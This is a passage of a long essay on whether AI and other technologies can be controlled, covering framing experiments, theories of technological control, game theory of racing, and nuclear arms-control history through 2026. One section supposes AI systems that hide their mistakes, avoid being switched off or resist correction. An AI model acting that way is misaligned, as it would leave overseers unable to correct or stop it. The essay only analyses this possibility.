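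| Hou and colleagues, warning | No second version for comparison | The same, and confidence in safety testing | Confidence in testing fell; fear of losing control inconclusive |

The 2026 experiment used a warning that mixes imagery with content: AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" and the clock is ticking. The nuclear comparison is also a claim about how powerful AI will be, and the ticking clock is also a claim about time. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, which fits their results. But they did not write a version of the warning without the nuclear comparison and the clock, so the experiment cannot show how much the imagery added.

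The effects of metaphors are harder to isolate than those of verbs because metaphors often imply a claim. "The genie is out of the bottle" implies that nobody can withdraw the technology. If the literal version includes that claim, both texts have the same meaning and the metaphor may seem to have no effect. If the literal version omits it, any effect might come from the implied claim. The best solution is to compare the metaphor with both literal versions. If people react to the metaphor as they do to the literal claim, it has worked as a shorter way of making the claim. If they react more strongly, the image has had an effect beyond the claim.

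FrameWorks Institute came close to this design in its third round, when it tested two very similar messages, one saying that AI "echoes" the biases of society and the other that it "amplifies" them. The institute also tested longer versions of both that added a claim about the interests of powerful people. Compared with the control group, the basic echo message raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 1.75%, and the longer version raised it by 6.5%. Both used the same metaphor, so the added claim probably accounts for most of the difference. The institute compared each message with no message, and its graphs don't compare "echo" with "amplify" directly.

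Human-like verbs may also be a weak test of the effects of stronger metaphors. People hear every day that a computer "thinks" or a phone "wants" a password, and they may no longer notice the comparison. A whole scene, such as a child holding a bomb, is harder to overlook. The 2026 result is a good reason to doubt that small changes of vocabulary matter much, but not a reason to be confident that a vivid story has no effect.

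### Whether repetition does what one reading does not

Defenders of metaphor research can reply that people hear about genies, races and Terminators for years, not just on one page, so many small effects may add up. Bingaman and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, as do Hou and colleagues. The 2013 crime study gives it some support, since the metaphor influenced people who had forgotten it, and such effects could build up without people noticing.

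Repeated exposure could also explain why reading one more message has so little effect. An American adult in 2026 has probably met the idea of a machine uprising hundreds of times, so the group that reads no message has already been exposed to the metaphor. The experiment measures only the effect of one more exposure. If so, *The Terminator* could have had a large effect decades ago that no experiment on adults today would detect.

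But effects do not always accumulate. They may fade within days, or people may grow bored with a warning they have heard too often. People also hear opposing messages, and in the 2020 survey those who read both the hopeful and the frightening message ended up between the other two groups. Pew's polls give little sign of a steady build-up, because Americans' concern about AI has barely changed since 2023 despite three years of alarming headlines. This doesn't rule out an effect, since frightening language might have raised concern while useful products lowered it by the same amount. Still, the claim that repetition has made the public fatalistic requires evidence of a change, which the polls on concern do not provide.

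Researchers could test whether repetition matters by sending people short articles every week for two months, with the same metaphor in each, and questioning them at the end and again some months later. If it does, the gap between the groups should grow from week to week and remain after the articles stop.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of metaphors of the unprepared user would give every group the same factual passage about AI and change only the metaphor. One group would read that AI is like a genie that nobody can put back in the bottle. A second would read about an apprentice whose master returns and stops the spell, and a third about a child with a live bomb and no adult nearby. A fourth could read about a cable car at the top of a hill with its brakes still on. A fifth would read the passage with no metaphor. Other groups would read literal statements that people can or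 cannot control AI, to show how much of any effect comes from the metaphor's implied claim about control.

The experiment would need separate questions about danger and control. Participants would say how harmful they expect AI to be and whether they expect anyone to prevent its development, limit who gets it, reduce its harm or withdraw it if necessary. They would also say whether governments could do these things and, separately, whether they will. Everyone would answer the same questions, which would avoid the problem with the control questions in the 2026 experiment. An open question about what the comparison meant would show whether readers of the apprentice version had noticed the master.

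The experiment would be affordable. Researchers would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.17 standard deviations between two groups. The five main groups would need about 2,700 people in total, fewer than the FrameWorks Institute questioned in its second round alone.

The most useful comparison would be between the genie and the apprentice. Both stories are about magic that gets out of control, but only the apprentice's story includes someone who can stop it. If people base their expectations of control on the story, readers of the apprentice version should expect more control than readers of the genie version, even if AI frightens both groups equally. If the two groups give the same answers about control, readers are probably taking only the idea that AI is dangerous from either story.

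## Theories of why technology can or cannot be controlled

Experiments on readers cannot show whether the genie or the apprentice is the better guide to real technology, because that depends on how people come to build, adopt and abandon technologies. Theorists disagree about how this happens. Some think nobody steers the process, or that rivalry leaves nobody free to stop. Others think people constantly shape technology and could do it better. Each view implies something about the past, so historical evidence can contradict it.

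### Technology that nobody steers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping case that technology cannot be controlled in *La Technique* (1954), translated into English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" Ellul meant any method rationally designed for maximum efficiency, including advertising and personnel management as well as machines. He argued that modern people choose methods for their efficiency, and that because calculation can identify the most efficient method in any situation, they have no choice left to make. He also argued that every new method creates problems that only further methods can solve, as cars created a need for traffic engineering. If Ellul was right, technology grows by its own logic, and the people who seem to be in charge merely approve the result of a calculation.

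Ellul's theory predicts that no society will refuse a more efficient method for long on moral grounds, or give up one that works. A lasting refusal would count against the theory, provided that historians define efficiency before examining the case. Otherwise a defender can claim that any abandoned technology must have been inefficient. The theory's weakest premise is the idea of a single most efficient method, since efficiency depends on what people want. A train uses less fuel than a car, but a car is more convenient, and no calculation can settle which matters more.

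The American political theorist Langdon Winner shared Ellul's worry but did not think the outcome was inevitable. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) argues that modern systems are too complex for anyone to understand as a whole, and that people are glad not to have to, since the point of a device is to get a result without thinking about how. Habits and institutions form around these systems. One consequence is what Winner calls "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have (Mars Hill Audio). He concludes that technology comes to govern much of life without anyone having decided that it should. He calls this "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, and compares it to the American founders sleeping through the 1787 convention that wrote their constitution.

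This theory leaves more room for control than Ellul's does, because sleepwalkers can wake up. Winner likewise reads *Frankenstein* as a story about neglect, in which Victor's failure to plan for the creature's place among people is a greater fault than making it. Victor first believes that his creation will be perfect, and later that it is a disaster nothing can be done about, and both beliefs give him an excuse not to look after it.

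If Winner is right, a technology that somebody has a standing duty to watch after its release should do less damage than a similar one nobody watches. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needs to understand the whole system. He thought that if officials change things in small steps and every important interest has an agency guarding it, thousands of local adjustments will add up to sensible results. Winner replies that nothing guarantees this when systems become very complex or change very fast, and points to modern cities, where many separate improvements have also produced chaos. His reply is a reason to doubt Lindblom's argument, but we can't tell from it when small steps will fail. They presumably work best when mistakes show up early and are easy to fix.

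### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much of the economy and daily life depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Towns could still have grown up around another kind of transport, but nobody yet knew of a good reason to prefer one.

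Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. In Collingridge's dilemma, sensing fails early in a technology's life and intervention fails later. If Collingridge is right, the historical record should show that early rules missed the harms that turned out to matter, and that later rules cost more and achieved less. If people have often foreseen a technology's main danger and prevented it cheaply, the dilemma is a weaker tendency than he thought.

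One response is to improve forecasting. Winner recounts in *Democratic Shaping of Technology* that the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study emerging technologies and advise it. Congress closed the office in 1995. Collingridge doubted that forecasting could ever be good enough, and wanted people to keep technologies easy to change once their effects became known. He thought a good decision was one whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. By this standard, small units are better than giant ones, short construction times are better than long ones, and people should avoid relying so heavily on one system that changing it becomes impractical.

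Winner's similar suggestions include flexible systems that non-experts can understand, and agreements to do without a device such as the car or the telephone for a while to learn how people depend on it. *Radical Optionality* makes the related argument that governments should keep their policy options on AI open because nobody knows what capabilities, benefits and risks it will bring.

If the remedy works, societies should have found it easier to control technologies made of small, replaceable parts than large interlocking systems. The remedy cannot help when the first mistake is irreparable. A company that keeps its options open may also lose to a rival that commits everything to one design.

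### The competition game

Another argument that technology cannot be controlled is based on competition, and AI developers themselves use it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it were possible, but that without a coordinated global slowdown the technology continues at breakneck speed. The premises are that each actor does better by building, whatever the others do, and that nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. It follows that everyone builds, even if everyone would prefer that nobody did.

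A game with two players, A and B, shows how this works. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose whether to build or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This happens even if neither is greedy or foolish. A promise to hold back doesn't change the outcome, because each would still gain by breaking it.

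Verification can change the result. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and inspectors have a chance *q* of catching a cheat in time for the other side to build too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 5 − 4*q*, on average. This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheats in time. If a secret project were worth 20 instead of 5, they would have to catch about 90%.

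**Repeated play** can also sustain restraint, without inspectors. Suppose each player can see what the other did in past rounds, and each holds back until the other builds, then builds in every later round. Cheating gains a player 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). A player therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if they expect at least one more round on average, which means at least a 50% chance after each round that the game continues. But this depends on there being later rounds. If the winner of a race gained a permanent advantage, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating.

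**A shared fear** changes the payoffs. Suppose both players believe that building creates a danger, which lowers each player's payoff by 3 whether one or both of them build.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, since 3 is better than 2. But if B builds, A prefers to build, since −2 is better than −3. The outcomes where both hold back and where both build are each stable, and the players need to trust each other to reach the better one. If each builder instead adds a separate danger that lowers each player's payoff by 3, then if both build, each gets 1 − 6 = −5. Holding back is then better even when the other side builds.

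Much depends on how much danger one more builder adds. A laboratory that says it may as well build because others will assumes that it adds little danger. Some go further and argue that holding back would leave the field to less responsible developers, which implies that their own participation reduces the danger. Game theory cannot establish either of these factual claims.

If the competition argument is right, restraint will be rare where a secret head start is valuable, and more common where cheating is visible, where rivals expect to deal with each other for a long time, or where both sides fear the technology. The argument would be hard to defend if states had often given up large advantages to rivals they could not monitor and did not trust.

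### When belief in inevitability makes it true

In the game with a shared danger, A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A sees a 60% chance that B will hold back, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 to A, and building is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. If A sees only a 40% chance, holding back is worth −0.6 and building −0.4, so A builds. If talk of inevitability lowers both players' estimates from 60% to 40%, both build, and the prediction comes true even though the technology has not changed.

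The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors all expect it to fail and so withdraw their money.

Some AI developers may be in a similar position. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Ruxandra Teslo's account of a feeling of inevitability among people who create AI, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop themselves. A player who prefers mutual restraint but does not trust the other side would want the same thing. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) instead accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Dario Amodei has called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, but the same reasoning applies to his own view that powerful AI is bound to arrive.

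A false belief can also hold a technology back in one country without stopping it elsewhere. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that for centuries people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. The Dutch, who had no such belief, were sawing timber with windmills from the 1590s.

A player's beliefs about the other side make no difference if the player would build regardless of what the other side did. In the first table, A gains by building even if A is certain that B will hold back, so greater confidence in control would not help without a change in the payoffs. Technologies that are cheap, easy to copy and useful to anyone who has them tend to create this situation. The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading, using measures that included export controls and a criminal investigation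 of a programmer. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts this effort. Officials clearly did not think the spread of encryption was inevitable, but it spread anyway, helped by court rulings and a change in government policy.

A belief that a technology is inevitable does not always fulfil itself. Maas lists technologies that many people thought inevitable at the time but nobody built. Self-fulfilling belief is still the only way metaphors could affect control itself. An image of an unstoppable genie might make restraint harder, but only if the decision depends on trust and the image changes what the decision-makers expect.

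### An urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's 2019 article "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that if invention continues under three present conditions, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. The first condition is that states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The second is that countries cannot reliably solve global problems that require all of them to cooperate. The third is that people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

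Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes". If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials such as glass, metal and a battery, cities would not have survived long, however sensible most people were. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, which he regards as luck.

A good record so far is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may seem. Suppose people have made 100 inventions that might have been black balls, and none was. If each had carried a 3% risk, the probability of drawing none would have been about 5%, which is low but not negligible. At that rate, the next 100 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one black ball. The record is also subject to an extreme selection effect, because a civilisation that drew a black ball would leave nobody to record it.

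Researchers can use history to test whether people have been safe because of good policy or because dangerous things are hard to make. If Bostrom is right, control should have been strongest over technologies that need rare materials and weakest over those that a person can make in a kitchen. His possible remedies include extremely effective policing, perhaps with surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could support a tyranny.

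### People who choose

Many historians and sociologists reject the idea that inventions arrive already finished, like balls drawn from an urn. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued this from the history of the bicycle. Young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring to ride, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous. Inventors tried many designs before the low "safety" bicycle became the standard. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until it won races.

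The theory's premises are that a new technology can take several forms, that different groups want different things from it, and that the winning form depends on whose problems it solves. It follows that technology could have developed differently. The theory predicts that the same invention will take different forms, or have different effects, in societies with different groups and rules. If Ellul were right, these societies should converge on the most efficient version.

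The most extreme form of this view holds that only the society around a technology matters. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner calls this the social determination of technology and considers it a useful corrective to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own internal dynamic.

But people can shape a technology without controlling it. Control requires a goal, and nobody in the 1870s set out to create the modern bicycle. Thousands of customers and inventors can produce an outcome that none of them planned. The bicycle's history shows that technology has no fixed path, which is necessary for control but not enough.

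In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say how people could keep control of AI. They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word does not mean minor. Their phrase is a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the argument that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Before a new capability affects society, companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. They argue that each stage is slow and gives people a chance to intervene, and that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people can stay in control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

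Slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to reform itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In a May 2026 essay, they point out that computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and that people responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, not by restricting access to computers. They oppose relying mainly on access restrictions to defend against AI, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the best systems within months.

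Bostrom agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why nuclear weapons were easier to control, but they draw different lessons. Of the four kinds of control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more from limiting the harm AI does than from deciding who gets it. Limiting harm works if defenders can keep up with attackers, but it would not be enough against a black ball, which one person could use to destroy a city.

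They are also more confident about what governments could do than about what governments will do. They call a government action "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer ordinary policymaking, but admit that the United States is bad at it and has invested too little in resilience.

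The latest general statement of the theory is Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in July. It calls the theory correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 guide had said that the theory would hold even then, and conceded only in a note that self-improvement would make it more likely to be wrong. Narayanan said he was not very worried about the possibility. Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) describes the opposing view, held by many people who work on AI, that AI will probably automate most of its own development within a few years and soon far exceed human ability.

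The history of electricity or the internet can show whether powerful technologies spread slowly and whether resilience limited their harm, but neither technology improved itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made testable predictions about AI, including that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

### Tools and systems that act by themselves

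Most of these theories treat technology as something people use. Ellul calls technique "autonomous" only in the sense that no person directs the whole, and it can include a tool as simple as a hammer. Sociologists who studied the bicycle likewise assume that people make all the choices. Winner comes closer to present concerns when he discusses computer programs that their programmers cannot understand and asks who would be responsible if one became lethal. But his remedies still assume that the technology will not resist when people take it apart.

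Collingridge's remedy depends on the same assumption. A power station does not resist being closed, but an AI system with its own aims might hide its mistakes or avoid being switched off. Clark thinks AI may become independent and perhaps able to develop its own successor. Reversibility would then have to include the ability to correct a system that resists correction.

The competition game covers such systems only if the payoffs change. The payoff of 5 for building alone applies only if the winner can use what it built. If the winner could not control the technology, having it might be worthless or harmful, and two well-informed rivals would have less reason to race. They might still race if each wrongly believed it could keep control. Bostrom's urn can include a system that acts by itself, but watching people would not be enough to contain it.

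Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. They write in their guide that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims does not seem particularly hard. This is the boldest claim in their theory, and the history of tools cannot confirm it.

Theories about tools would remain relevant even if AI systems acted by themselves because, as Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control without AI gaining it. If a town relied on an AI system to run its water supply and employed nobody who could do the job, it would lose control of its water when the system failed, whether or not the system had any aims.

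## The record of control over nuclear weapons and nuclear power

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people said that the atomic genie was out of the bottle. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed that nobody could stop the weapons from spreading, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Walt Disney's 1957 television film *Our Friend the Atom* used the image more cheerfully, retelling the story of the fisherman and the jinni with atomic energy as a jinni who ends up granting wishes.

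The saying implies that people will never forget how to make a bomb and that most countries able to make one will do so. People have not forgotten, but after more than eighty years, most countries able to make a bomb have not made one.

### A plan for an international owner

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government needed a proposal to present to it. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, oversaw a report that J. Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the State Department released the report to the public on 28 March.

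The report's starting point was that ordinary inspection would not be enough. A plant that prepares uranium for power stations can also prepare it for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan avoided the guesswork by changing who owned the plants:

1. An international Atomic Development Authority would take over the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onward, and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.
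2. Countries would keep only the safer activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine.
3. A country that ran its own uranium mine would therefore be breaking the rules whatever its reasons, and inspectors would not need to prove a plan to build bombs.
4. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized one, everyone would know at once, and the others would have perhaps a year to respond before it had bombs.
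5. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its own bombs.

The plan relied more on early warning than on punishment. In its history of the episode, Los Alamos National Laboratory stresses that the plan depended on openness and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it so that violators would face swift punishment and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" and that failure would make every man "the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams 2005, a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment).

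Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were making some. Neither side wanted to go first, even if both preferred mutual restraint, as in the game with a shared fear.

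The veto was also an obstacle, because the Soviet Union was usually outnumbered in the Security Council and relied on its veto for protection. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The two sides were still arguing in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

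It is unclear whether a better offer would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, which probably made its promise to disarm less convincing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, nevertheless find that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics as conditions that help. Both existed in 1946 and were enough for the United States to adopt the plan as official policy, but they did not produce a treaty.

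The United States meanwhile tried to control nuclear knowledge, with even less success. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how, starting in 1939, some physicists held back papers on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that such papers had become scarce in an American journal, took this to confirm that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. After the war, a US law made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Soviet spies had already obtained much of what it protected, and the article argues that excessive secrecy may have sped up the arms race.

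### Kennedy's warning and what slowed the spread

On 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that in the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them. Only ten countries have ever built them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. South Africa dismantled its arsenal. The other nine are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

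Kennedy was wrong about the number, but he gave it as a warning, to explain why he wanted a treaty against nuclear testing. A warning can fail to come true because people act on it. The reverse happened in Merton's example, where depositors' fear that a bank would fail caused it to fail. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial test ban that August, and broader measures followed.

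The most important agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It now has 191 parties. According to the UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those with them commit to pursuing disarmament. The treaty also promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that countries keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. They compare a country's uranium and plutonium with its records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. This works for the sites a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a weapons programme at undeclared sites, and the agency then asked countries to accept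 wider inspections.

Export controls also grew out of a failure. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main suppliers responded by forming a group to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions.

Some countries, notably West Germany and Japan, had less need for nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its support. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to weapons, and in 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a renewed effort.

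Other governments gave up weapons or programmes mainly for reasons of their own. Sweden abandoned a serious programme in the 1960s. South Africa had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s and dismantled them as its regional wars and white rule were ending. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and sent them to Russia. Ukraine received assurances about its borders in return. Russia later violated those assurances by invading, which may make other governments more reluctant to disarm.

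These measures only partly explain why more countries do not have nuclear weapons. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but many never wanted any, so their lack of weapons is not evidence of restraint. The countries that did show interest are better evidence. The political scientist Philipp Bleek lists about thirty that at least explored the possibility, so roughly two in three stopped before they had a bomb.

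President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, spread reactors and expertise around the world. Vermeer says that it probably accelerated proliferation, but that it also produced important parts of the system that later contained it, including the IAEA. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted only the instruments they were willing to accept, not the most foolproof ones. This describes the difference between the Baruch Plan and the NPT well. Signore Galilei similarly concludes that partial enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

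The number of nuclear weapons has fallen much further than the number of countries that have them. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026. Russia had 5,420 of these, the United States 5,042, China 620 and North Korea 60, according to a table from SIPRI (2026).

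The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on missiles kept at high alert. The total has fallen by more than 80% from its Cold War peak, but the danger has not necessarily fallen as much, because even fifty warheads could destroy fifty cities.

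### Near-accidents and luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Good engineering partly explains this record, as does deterrence, the mutual fear that Oppenheimer illustrated with his metaphor of two scorpions. But there were several close calls, so luck may also have mattered.

On the night of 23 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel from one wing and broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died, and both bombs fell. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

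Officials said at the time that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for such mechanisms, reviewed the accident in a secret memo that became public in 2013. As the plane broke up, its motion pulled out the rods that normally came free when a crew deliberately dropped a bomb. One bomb therefore went through the steps of a real attack. Its parachute opened, its timers ran, and its sensors sent a signal to fire when it touched the ground.

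Jones counted four safety devices on the bomb. One gave no protection in flight, and the break-up had defeated two others. The fourth, a low-voltage switch that the crew would have had to set to "arm", was still on "safe". Jones thought that an electrical short during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb, and concluded that this model was not safe enough to carry on routine flights.

The second bomb's parachute failed, and it buried itself in a muddy field. Its switch turned out to be in the "armed" position, apparently because of the impact, which also broke other parts the bomb needed in order to explode. Workers never recovered all of the bomb's uranium, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging deeply there.

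One of the four safety devices gave no protection in flight, and a single accident defeated two of the others together. Designers include four devices because they expect some to fail, so an engineer could fairly say that the safety system did its job. But several devices may give little more protection than one if their failures share a cause.

Other incidents involved false warnings. On 9 November 1979, US screens showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Another officer might have reported the attack as real, though his superiors could still have doubted the report.

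Eighty years without a nuclear war is good evidence against an annual risk of 4% or more, but it is consistent with a risk of 1%. If the risk had been 1% a year, the probability of avoiding war for all eighty years would have been 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 2% a year it would have been about 20%, and at 4% only about 4%. A steady risk of 1% a year would mean about a 55% chance of war in the next eighty years.

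The same method applies to the 32 serious accidents with US nuclear weapons that the Defense Department has listed for 1950 to 1980. If each had carried a 10% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of avoiding one every time would have been only about 3%. With a 5% chance each, it would have been 19%. These figures probably overstate how much the record can prove, because in some of the early accidents the bomb did not contain its nuclear core and could not have caused a nuclear explosion.

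The selection effect is much weaker here than for Bostrom's black balls. Many people would have survived an explosion at Goldsboro and could have recorded it, and some would probably have survived even a large nuclear war. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is therefore evidence that the weapons were fairly safe, but not that they were as safe as officials said.

People also reduced some of the risks after discovering them. The United States ended its routine flights with live hydrogen bombs in 1968 after another crash in Greenland, and later weapons have safety devices that are much less likely to all fail in an accident. The risk from false alarms is harder to eliminate while missiles stay on high alert, because leaders would have only minutes to decide what a warning meant.

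### Treaties under strain in 2026

The record of control has recently worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, although both sides said they were still observing the limits.

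Vladimir Putin had supported an extension, but Donald Trump called the treaty a bad deal that Russia was violating and asked for a better one. American officials objected that the treaty left out China and Russia's shorter-range weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September, after those six months had passed, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026).

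Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China has always refused three-way talks on reducing weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon (RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026)).

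It is too early to know whether an arms race will follow, since SIPRI's latest counts are from the month before New START expired. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell, because they no longer have the official figures that the treaty required and that Kristensen and Korda used.

The NPT is still in force, but its members can no longer agree on much. A review conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without a joint document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces this largely to a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president called the result "disastrous for this regime". When he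 asked members to at least agree on better procedures for future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

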